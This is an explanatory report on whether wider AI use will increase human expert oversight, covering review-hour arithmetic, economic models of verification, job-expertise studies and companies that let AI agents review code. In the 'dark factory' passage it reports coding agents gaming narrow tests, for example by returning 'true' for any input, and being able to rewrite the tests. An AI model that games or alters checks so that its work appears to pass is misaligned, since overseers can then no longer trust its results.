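# Will human expert oversight of AI grow as AI is more widely used?

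## What "more expert oversight" would mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to check what AI systems produce, correct the systems, and stop them when they go wrong. Engineers and psychologists faced the same problem decades ago in aviation and nuclear power, where people had to supervise machines that mostly ran themselves. Language models and AI agents have now brought it into ordinary office work. Language models learn from very large bodies of text and then write prose, answer questions or produce computer code. AI agents use these models to plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little further instruction. Somebody may have to check their output, so the spread of these systems raises the question of whether overseeing them will take more or fewer experienced people.

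*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight.

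The labour question concerns only human expert oversight, meaning oversight by a person with experience in the work the AI system does. This restriction matters because other people do much of the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chatbot providers warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend that they check its answers. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers who train to detect AI failures but are not experts in the task. All of these people oversee AI, but their work creates no demand for experienced radiologists or tax lawyers.

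Expert oversight takes in three kinds of work:

- **Validation** is checking an AI output before or after someone uses it. Travis Rehl, chief technology officer of the consultancy Innovative Solutions, described a typical case in IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*. His company's AI tool drafts the document that sets out what a customer will get, and a member of the sales team who knows the job must review and approve the draft.
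- **Tuning** is shaping a model's behaviour with expert examples, ratings, grading rules or corrections. Imagine a senior insurance adjuster who writes fifty model replies to claimants and scores a few hundred of the system's own drafts, which developers then use to retrain it. She has not checked any particular customer's letter, yet every later letter may change.
- **Supervision** is watching a running system with the power to stop or redirect it. A shift manager at a call centre does this when she follows a chatbot's live conversations and takes one over because the bot has offered a refund that the company does not give.

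### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People in the field use the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person's contribution, the person is a gate. If the system goes ahead by default but the person can block or change the result, the person is a switch. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, while a system that waits briefly for a veto and then acts has only a switch.

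In an audit, someone reads the daily logs or runs a weekly check after the system's decisions have taken effect, so any correction can change only its future behaviour. If a firm instead holds back a day's outputs until a reviewer has checked them, that is not an audit, because the reviewer can still stop a bad output. One machine can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

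Choosing among these arrangements is largely a matter of weighing their drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing aggregate performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends layering the three according to stakes, with individual approval reserved for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. It describes approval of every action as inherently impossible for an agent that acts many times during a long task.

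Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as today's default, and many expected a shift to monitoring as confidence in the systems grows. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports an expectation that overseeing agents will become more common in less critical tasks and among a wider range of people. These are forecasts by people close to the work, and the tools for less time-consuming oversight are not yet well proven. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and audit mechanisms and found many prototypes but fewer tests in realistic operation. Still, if the forecasts are right, a firm could keep a person responsible for every system it runs and spend far fewer hours on each output.

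### Need, practice and effect

"We need more oversight", "more oversight is taking place" and "oversight works" are separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little to settle the others.

Whether more expert oversight is needed depends on how often unreviewed AI outputs would be wrong, how much harm the errors would do, and whether a competent person could prevent that harm at a tolerable price. Showing that oversight is needed does not show whether any employer pays for it.

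Oversight in practice can be measured by how much AI output people check. In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations that use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, reports that 27% of respondents said employees review all AI-generated content before use. A similar share said people check 20% of it or less, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that everything is reviewed. The figures are self-reported and more than two years old, so they are no guide to current levels, but they show how widely practice can vary among organisations using the same sort of technology.

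Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, not by hours worked or forms signed. Overseers can miss errors or introduce their own. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, is one reason a review that looks diligent may achieve little. Gaube and colleagues consider automation bias most serious when a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. Baum and Laux make a compatible point about their gates and switches. They say that effective oversight typically requires a person to be in the right position, but that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

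So one of these claims can be true while another is false. A hospital could double its review hours and prevent no more harm, because tired staff approve whatever appears on the screen. It could also cut the hours and prevent more harm, by sending its best radiologist only the kinds of scans that the software tends to get wrong.

### Counting review hours

Much of the disagreement about practice comes down to one identity:

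**total review hours = number of outputs × review share × review time**

The review share is the fraction of outputs that a human expert examines, and review time is the expert hours spent on each output examined. Suppose a firm's AI system drafts 1,000 documents a month and an expert spends 30 minutes reading each one, for a total of 500 hours. If output rises tenfold while the review share falls from 100% to 20% and review time halves to 15 minutes, experts read 2,000 documents and the total is still 500 hours. The table varies one or two of the terms at a time.

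| Invented case | Outputs a month | Review share | Review time | Total review hours | Average review per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100% | 30 min | 500 | 30 min |
| Tenfold output, total flat | 10,000 | 20% | 15 min | 500 | 3 min |
| Share falls less | 10,000 | 30% | 15 min | 750 | 4.5 min |
| Share falls further | 10,000 | 10% | 15 min | 250 | 1.5 min |
| Review time does not fall | 10,000 | 20% | 30 min | 1,000 | 6 min |
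| Nothing falls | 10,000 | 100% | 30 min | 5,000 | 30 min |

When output rises tenfold, total review hours rise only if the share of documents reviewed, multiplied by the time per review, stays above one tenth of its old value. If careful reading still takes 30 minutes, the firm's experts have less to do than at the start only if they review fewer than one document in ten. Predicting hours of review therefore requires forecasts of the review share and review time as well as of AI use.

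It is also unsafe to forecast the review share and the time per review separately, because a change in one can affect the other. A firm that cuts its review share will usually turn to selective review, choosing which outputs to send to a person by risk, uncertainty or sampling. If it chooses by risk, the expert gets the hard documents, which may take 45 minutes each instead of the previous average of 30. In the example, reviewing 20% of 10,000 documents at 45 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, three times the starting figure. Review time can also fall, either because better tools help a qualified person establish more quickly whether an output is right or because the reviewer has stopped reading closely. The identity gives the same number of hours in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of the review's effect.

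This measure fits validation and auditing best. It can also be applied to supervision by treating a conversation or a car journey as the "output", though this is somewhat forced. It does not fit tuning, because a week of expert grading may alter millions of later outputs, so hours spent on tuning need to be counted separately.

"Growth" in oversight is ambiguous too. In the row of the table where hours rise to 750, the average document gets 4.5 minutes of expert attention, down from 30, so there is more oversight in total but much less per output. Headcount can also change independently of hours. The extra 250 hours could come from two new full-time reviewers, or from five more hours a month for each of fifty existing employees, in which case the firm would not advertise any jobs. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United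 States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, while nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the past three years. That result does not isolate reviewers, but it is a reason not to infer headcount from adoption. Pay can also move differently from hours. If review hours halve and the hourly rate rises by half because good reviewers are scarce, reviewers earn more per hour but the firm's total bill falls by a quarter.

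### How quickly use is growing

Evidence on the number of AI outputs is mostly indirect, because surveys count the firms that use AI, not the documents or decisions it produces. The U.S. Census Bureau put the share of American businesses using AI at 22% at the end of July 2026, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year, and its surveys suggest a further 3-point rise within six months (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). Figures from before November 2025 are not safely comparable, because the Bureau widened its question that month from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms using AI also understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted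 by employment.

Agents are spreading fastest in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say they are scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

None of these figures measures the volume of AI output, and much of the use may be shallow. Tran cites a Census survey from February in which about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any specified task. But Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says the number of tokens companies consume and generate (the fragments of text in which providers meter AI use) has risen faster than the price per token has fallen. It is reasonable to treat AI output as rising, though we can't tell from these figures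 whether it has doubled or grown tenfold. The dispute is over what happens to the other terms in the identity and whether the hours of oversight do any good.

Some people expect human expert oversight to grow as AI is more widely used. They think AI's output and risks will increase faster than review becomes more efficient, so a larger number of experienced people will be needed to validate, tune and supervise it. Others expect AI reviewers, systems that check, score or approve the work of an AI system or a person, to take over most of the checking and leave human experts a small and shrinking share. A more pessimistic view is that people will keep signing off AI's work because rules require or customers want a human name on it, but will give each approval less and less time and attention until it is a formality.

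## The case that wider use needs more experts

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating industrial plants and aircraft cockpits makes skilled people more necessary. She observed that designers who regard the operator as slow and unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but has had no practice controlling it after months of watching. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

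The same argument applies easily to AI, and Shilpi Handa of the market-research firm IDC recently made it in Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills*. She thinks the industry has talked at length about the routine work AI will remove but has overlooked the demand it creates for people who can check the results. She expects a market to emerge for independent human validation of AI decisions.

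Bainbridge's paper only partly supports this case, because it concerns how skilled each operator must be, not how many operators a plant employs. A plant that replaced twelve manual controllers with two highly trained monitors would be consistent with her argument. She also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so she assigned that job to automatic alarms. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has no obvious standard to judge them by, which she called "an impossible task". Her paper is good evidence that automation can increase the need for skill, but it gives little reason to expect that skilled people will catch the failures.

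### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Economists have reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. When the price of something falls, people use more of it and also want more of its complements, the things that are useful alongside it. The three economists see judgement, which means working out how much each possible result of a decision matters, as the complement of prediction.

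Suppose a bank's software estimates a 3% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. To decide whether to block the payment, the bank needs to know what a fraud costs and what it costs to insult an honest customer. If it values these at $500 and $20, it should block any payment with a fraud probability above about 3.8% (20 ÷ 520), so it should let this one through. Somebody had to come up with the $500 and the $20, because the software supplied only the probability. When predictions cost less, more decisions of this sort are worth taking, so Agrawal and colleagues foresaw "more opportunities to exercise human judgment".

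However, the bank has to set those two figures only once. The software can then apply them to a million payments without further human judgement. Judgement can therefore become more valuable as prediction spreads while taking the same number of hours. In oversight terms, setting the figures is closer to tuning than to validation.

The three economists have themselves narrowed the claim that prediction and judgement are complements. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), they limit judgement to decisions whose objective nobody can write as code, and they find that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019)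 adds that the two are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends a great deal on whether firms can then automate the decision entirely. Whether these conditions hold is more or less the point in dispute.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The most developed version of the case is *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu. They model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean roughly AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks. They expect verification to stay scarce but not judgement, because agents that plan and learn will take over much of the judging. A manager who can recognise good work can easily check what one agent produces, but she doesn't have enough hours to check a hundred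 agents running at once.

In their model every task has two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes for an agent to do the task. It rises with the difficulty of the task and falls as computing power and stored knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is:

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ experience**

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether an output was good, which is milliseconds for a compile error and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience is in the denominator because a seasoned expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

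Catalini and colleagues base the cost of a check on the delay during which the expert is answerable for an error that nobody has found yet, rather than on the minutes spent reading. A check that takes an hour can therefore still be prohibitively expensive, and spending on verification could rise steeply even if total review hours stayed the same.

A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the human wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for assurance on that task. The two tests divide all work into four zones:

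| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Too expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The *verifiable share* is the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The *measurability gap* is the fraction of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the fraction that people can afford to verify.

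Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen. More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task, but people need years of work to build up experience. The supply of experienced people may even shrink, since juniors lose the work they would have learned from and experts' corrections are used to train the AI that replaces them. Firms will still deploy agents in what the paper calls the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is cheap to automate but expensive to check, because they save money immediately and other people bear part of the damage.

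The paper's formula for that damage gives the best argument for more checking:

**harmful unverified work = agents' work × unverified share × (1 − alignment)**

Alignment here measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intend. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, half of it unverified, with alignment of 0.9. A tenth of the unverified work, or 50 units, is then harmful. If the agents' work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the harmful part grows to 500 units. Bringing it back to 50 by checking alone would require raising the verified share from 50% to 95%. Verified work would then have to increase nineteenfold, from 500 units to 9,500.

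But improving alignment from 0.9 to 0.99 would also bring the figure back to 50, with half the work still unverified. Verified work would then have to grow only tenfold, in line with use. The need for checking grows faster than the use of AI only if the systems improve too slowly to offset their wider use, and the formula doesn't predict how quickly they will improve.

### A worked example

Suppose the wage is 60, the verification budget is 40, and the economy has four equally important tasks. Every expert has an experience level of 6, and the feedback delays are invented to give round numbers.

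| Task | Feedback delay | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | Safe Industrial |
| B | 20 | 2 | 200 | Runaway Risk |
| C | 2 | 100 | 20 | Human Artisan |
| D | 50 | 300 | 500 | Pure Tacit |

Agents can do tasks A and B for less than the wage, so half of all tasks are cheap to automate. People can affordably check A and C, which are also half of all tasks. The measurability gap is therefore ½ − ½ = 0, even though task B is cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Task B makes up a quarter of the economy and half of what the agents do.

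This happens because the gap is one fraction minus another. Both fractions include the Safe Industrial Zone, so it cancels out, leaving the Runaway Risk Zone minus the Human Artisan Zone. Task C, which people can check but agents can't do cheaply, therefore offsets task B, even though being able to check C doesn't help anyone who has to rely on B.

The measurability gap can also change when the amount of unverified work does not. If computing power doubles, the cost of automating each task falls by half. Task C now costs 50 to automate, so it becomes worth automating, and because it is still affordable to verify, it joins the Safe Industrial Zone. The gap rises from zero to a quarter, but safely automated work has doubled and task B is still the only unverified part of the economy.

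Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap is a net figure and that the Runaway Risk Zone drives the danger. They keep the gap as a gauge because the two quantities become equal once agents can do everything. In the example, this happens if computing power grows a little more than fivefold, and both then equal one half. Before then, the gap can be misleading. Their equation for how fast agents drift away from human intentions also uses the gap, so a gap of zero gives no drift, even with task B running unchecked. Measuring the Runaway Risk Zone directly is a better way to estimate how much expert checking is missing.

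### Why abundant execution makes checking valuable

The claim that experts gain from all this rests on how the model combines two kinds of capacity. Measurable capacity is work that people and verified agents can do interchangeably. Non-measurable capacity is expert time multiplied by experience, and it covers the steering and checking that nobody has managed to reduce to a metric. Catalini and colleagues combine the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which more of one input makes the other more productive:

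**effective labour = (non-measurable capacity)^(1−α) × (measurable capacity)^α**

The constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on measurable capacity. Under this formula, one more unit of expert capacity adds (1 − α) × (measurable ÷ non-measurable)^α to effective labour. An additional unit of expertise is therefore worth more when there is more measurable capacity for each unit of expert capacity.

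If α is 0.5 and there are 100 units each of measurable capacity and expert capacity, effective labour is 100, and another unit of expert capacity would add 0.5. If verified agents then multiply measurable capacity by sixteen, effective labour rises to 400, and another unit of expert capacity adds 2, four times as much as before, although the experts have not changed. Only verified agents have this effect, because unverified work adds nothing to effective labour in the model.

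If pay follows contribution, the experts earned 50 out of 100 at the start and earn 200 out of 400 now. Their income has quadrupled, but their share of the total is still half. The share stays constant because the Cobb-Douglas form fixes the elasticity of substitution (how readily firms can replace one input with another) at exactly 1. Catalini and colleagues chose the form because it is easy to work with, not because anyone had estimated the elasticity for expert checking. They mention that a more general function would allow other values but do not work out the consequences for income. The next table shows those consequences for the same sixteenfold increase.

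| Elasticity of substitution | Effective labour | Value of one more unit of expert capacity | Experts' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 188 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 400 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 (easier to substitute) | 625 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Perfect substitutes | 850 | 0.50 | 6% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, experts still earn two and a half times what they did before, but four-fifths of the income goes elsewhere. If experts are perfectly substitutable, they earn no more than before. If nothing can replace them, they collect nearly all the income, but the economy grows much less. The claim that scarce verification becomes more valuable therefore holds unless substitution is perfect, but experts keep their share of income only if the elasticity is 1 or lower.

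### Scarcity by definition

If substitution became easier, a firm would presumably use a cheap automated test where it used to want an expert's opinion. The model does not count this as substitution. Catalini and colleagues define a check that becomes measurable, as when software has to pass a fixed set of tests, as execution and move it into measurable capacity. Non-measurable capacity is whatever remains.

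This makes the scarcity of human checking partly true by definition. Suppose a lawyer verifies an AI-drafted brief by looking up each citation and then deciding whether the argument holds together. If a program takes over the citations, the model reclassifies that part of her job, and whatever remains is by definition the part that needs her. No amount of automated checking could count against the claim that the unmeasured remainder needs people, and the theory is consistent with that remainder taking ten hours or ten minutes.

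This objection isn't fatal, because a definition can still pick out something important, and Catalini and colleagues describe the residual as a retreating frontier, not as work permanently reserved for humans. But it does mean that a forecast of expert work needs evidence from outside the model to estimate the size of the residual. That size depends heavily on how far AI systems can check other AI systems. Catalini and colleagues call such checking a false economy because, they argue, the checker will share the blind spots of the system it checks.

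### More valuable or more common?

Even if the residual is large, a higher value for checking does not guarantee that people will do more of it. The production function does provide a reason to spend more time on non-measurable work, which includes checking AI. Suppose people have 100 hours to divide between measurable and non-measurable work, with α at 0.5. Without agents, the most productive split is 50 hours each. If verified agents contribute the equivalent of 50 hours of measurable work, the most productive choice is for people to spend 75 hours on non-measurable work. If the agents contribute 100, it is for people to spend all their hours there. Someone who expects oversight to grow could fairly cite this calculation, but it is not in the paper, which does not solve for how people divide their time. Non-measurable work also includes setting goals and dealing with novel problems, so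 the added hours may not go to checking.

Greater demand for experts could also reduce the share of work that anyone checks. If experts become more valuable, their wages should rise, and the wage is part of the cost to verify. If the wage in the four-task example rises from 60 to 150 and the verification budget stays at 40, the cost to verify task C goes from 20 to 50, so firms no longer pay to verify it. Automating C costs 100, so the higher wage also gives firms a reason to automate it. C, which people used to do themselves, then moves into the Runaway Risk Zone, and half the economy in the example is now automated without affordable checks.

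In Catalini and colleagues' core equations, the verifiable share depends on wages, delays, experience and the budget, but not on how many hours experts have available. Hiring a thousand more reviewers with the same experience would therefore leave the share unchanged. Catalini and colleagues clearly believe that hours matter, and one of their extensions lets verification effort increase the share. But the familiar picture of reviewers overwhelmed by volume comes more from their prose than from the central model.

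They expect firms to hire expert verifiers where failure is costly to the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but to deploy AI without expert review where harm is diffuse or enforcement is weak. Even firms that hire experts will ration them through sampling and triage, since deployment can grow much faster than the supply of qualified people. The best-paid experts may be concentrated in a few large companies that guarantee AI systems' work and pay when it fails. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini similarly predicts that profits will go to companies that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them.

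Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws. Handa writes in the Cyprus Mail that AI tools have flooded these programmes with more submissions than anyone can verify, and that at least one major platform responded by pausing programmes. The need for expert review had clearly risen, but the platform dealt with it by taking in less work.

### When automation raises the expertise a job demands

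The models so far treat expertise as a single pool, but real jobs combine expert tasks with routine ones, and the effect of automation depends on which it removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from the observation that a person can hold a job only if they can do every task in it that machines don't. Automating the easier tasks makes the job more expert on average, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. Automating the hardest tasks opens the job to people who could not have done it before, so employment grows and pay falls.

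To test these predictions, they compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks each occupation had gained or lost. They used the vocabulary of each task to score its expertise, assuming that specialised work is described in rare words tied to a particular field. Both predictions held when they compared the changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

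Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks kept problem-solving that required training, while the inventory clerks were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation (US) | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
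| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and their number fell by almost a third. This weakens the case that AI will create more jobs for expert reviewers. If AI takes over first drafts and document searches in a law office and lawyers still decide whether the result is sound, the remaining work requires more expertise. Autor and Thompson's evidence suggests that lawyers' pay would then rise and their number would fall, relative to the rest of the workforce. If AI instead takes over the legal analysis and leaves somebody to confirm that the form is complete, employment may grow, but the people hired will not be experts.

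The evidence covers an earlier generation of computers, and the reason for the fall in numbers is uncertain. Autor and Thompson attribute it to a smaller supply of qualified people, but acknowledge that higher productivity might have met the demand for bookkeeping with fewer workers. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), they suggest AI could also lower the barriers to exclusive occupations, so that more people with suitable training could do valuable work in medicine or law.

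One finding in *Expertise* favours growth. Occupations that gained tasks tended to add workers, whereas those whose remaining tasks became more expert tended to lose them. If checking AI is an additional task that nobody had to do before, it could raise both the number of experts and their pay. A 2026 study by Autor and three co-authors, described in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, similarly finds that new kinds of work create demand for scarce expertise and that the people who have it earn a premium. A hospital that hires a doctor to test its diagnostic software every month has created this kind of work, but an accountant who now approves reports instead of writing them has the old job with most of its tasks removed.

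## The two opposing cases: checking by machines, and human review in name only

The accountant who now approves reports instead of writing them may lose that task too, if software becomes good enough to do the approving. Or she may keep it but have so many reports to approve that she stops reading them. Programmers already argue about both possibilities, because coding agents (AI agents that write and test computer code) can produce more than people have time to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that blames human review for holding back the productivity gains expected from AI, and another that wants people accountable and involved at every step.

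### The case for checking by machines

The case starts from falling error rates, because even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent takes 100 steps to build a feature, with a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake at each step, it finishes without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 0.1% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), chief technology officer of the security software company StrongDM, dates a change of this kind to October 2024. He recalls that long runs of agent-written code used to pile up errors until the product collapsed, but that with a new model that month, correct work began to accumulate instead.

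In July 2025 McCarthy and two colleagues formed a team with two rules: people may not write any of the code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places this at the top of a five-level scale of AI programming. The top level is called the "dark factory", after plants that robots run with the lights off.

McCarthy's team first relied on ordinary tests, but agents wrote code that passed narrow tests without working, for example by returning "true" whatever the input. Agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and often stores them outside the code. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team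 has also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

OpenAI has tried something similar. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that three engineers, later seven, built in five months with the company's coding agent, Codex. The agents produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. At roughly 670 lines per pull request and the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer a day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines daily to review everything. Instead, the rule was that "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to". AI reviewers comment on each pull request, and the coding agent revises it until they approve. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo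 said that most human review now happens after the code has been added to the codebase.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes a general argument for this practice. He thinks reading colleagues' code was never as useful as programmers believed. Code review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, changes often wait more than a day for comments, and most comments are about style and small improvements. An AI reviewer can look at every change immediately, with access to the whole history of the code and its tests. He would have an independent agent approve routine changes and bring in people only when the agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

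The economic part of his argument does not require AI reviewers to be better than people. Suppose an expert's half-hour review costs $50, 5% of outputs contain an error that would cost $2,000, and the expert catches 60% of those errors. Each review prevents $60 of damage on average (0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000), so it is worth paying for. Now suppose an AI reviewer that costs almost nothing checks the outputs first and also catches 60% of the errors. Only 2% of outputs are still wrong when they reach the expert. Even if she caught all of the remaining errors, her review would prevent only $40 of damage on average and still cost $50. It would be worth paying for only when an error would cost more than $2,500, or about $4,200 if she catches 60% of the remaining errors.

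Monperrus presents no new data, and his evidence that agents have reached this level is uneven. He calls results from SWE-bench the most direct evidence. On this benchmark, agents fix faults in open-source software and pass if the project's tests succeed. People had already reported the faults and written the tests, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can notice unreported faults, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

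### How far review would have to fall

Machine checking reduces total expert hours only if the share of output that experts review, multiplied by the time each review takes, falls faster than output rises. Sending experts only the exceptions can reduce their time per change substantially. If experts used to spend 30 minutes on every change, and AI reviewers now pass them one change in twenty, the average falls to 3 minutes per change, even if these harder cases take an hour each.

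That cut happens only once, though, while output may keep growing. If output doubles every year, total review hours return to their starting level after about three years and four months. To keep them from rising after that, the share of output reviewed multiplied by the time per case has to halve every year. Output can also grow much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reports OpenAI's claim that merged pull requests rose sixfold in three weeks on some teams after they adopted Symphony, a system that gives each open task its own agent. Those teams could hold review hours steady only by cutting the average human review time per pull request to a sixth of its previous level in the same three weeks.

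Machines could therefore do nearly all the checking while demand for expert reviewers still grew. Suppose experts now check every item, and output then rises a hundredfold. If AI reviewers handle 98% of it and experts check the other 2%, spending as long on each item as before, the experts work twice as many hours. So people who expect AI to take over most of the checking and people who expect to need more experts may both be right. Experts would have less to do only if the share of items they check, or the time they spend on each, fell by enough to outweigh the growth in output.

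### Someone has to decide what counts as correct

An automated check compares an output with a standard. The usual reply to the case for machine checking is that a person has to supply that standard, and the companies that have gone furthest with machine checking agree. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. Lopopolo writes that people at OpenAI set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes.

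They also have to decide how strict the AI reviewers should be. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the coding agent at first acted on every comment from the reviewing agent, so some changes never settled. His team instructed the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor complaints, and allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject comments. Reviewers with those instructions will let more problems through, and somebody who understands the product has to decide how many are acceptable given what the software is for.

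This is a good argument that expertise will still matter, but a weaker one that experts will have more work. Lopopolo describes an alert that went off because some code had no time limit on a network request. He asked Codex to fix the code and to change the team's written standards to require a limit on every network request. He had to notice the problem only once, because the rule then applied to all later code. His team also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until it wrote down its preferences as rules that agents enforce. In this report's terms, the team replaced validation with tuning.

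It is uncertain how long such a rule would last. One of the interviewers worried that a permanent rule would meet exceptions its author had not thought of. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software website about Lopopolo's post, similarly argues that automated guides and checks are meant to spell out what experienced developers know, but "can only go so far". It recommends directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

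Neither McCarthy's post nor Lopopolo's gives a defect rate or compares the results with those of a team that reviews its code. Lopopolo's product had hundreds of users, nearly all inside OpenAI, and he warns that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment. He does not know whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. These accounts show that a capable team can ship working software with little human review, but not that a bank or a hospital could do so safely, especially if AI reviewers miss the same errors as the systems they check.

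### The case that review becomes nominal

Monperrus thinks that reviewers mostly rubber-stamp code written by agents, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The only work he cites for this dates from 2015, before coding agents existed, but many people share his suspicion. He concludes that organisations should drop mandatory review. Others accept his description but expect organisations to keep requiring human approval.

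The simplest reason to expect human review in name only is a shortage of time. If a firm has 100 expert hours a week to review 200 items, each item can get 30 minutes. If AI raises output to 1,000 items and an expert must still approve every one, each gets 6 minutes. Review hours and jobs are unchanged, but there are five times as many signed approvals, so anyone counting approvals would conclude that oversight had expanded.

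Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as:

**number of items × time each item needs ≤ reviewers' available time**

When the left side is larger, reviewers skip some items or give all of them less attention than they need. More errors then go undetected, both because there are more items and because reviewers catch a smaller fraction of the errors. The next table continues the example with more invented figures. It assumes that 5% of items contain an error and that an expert catches 80% of errors in a half-hour review and 30% in a six-minute one.

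| Weekly arrangement | Expert hours | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, all for 30 min | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000 items, all for 6 min | 100 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
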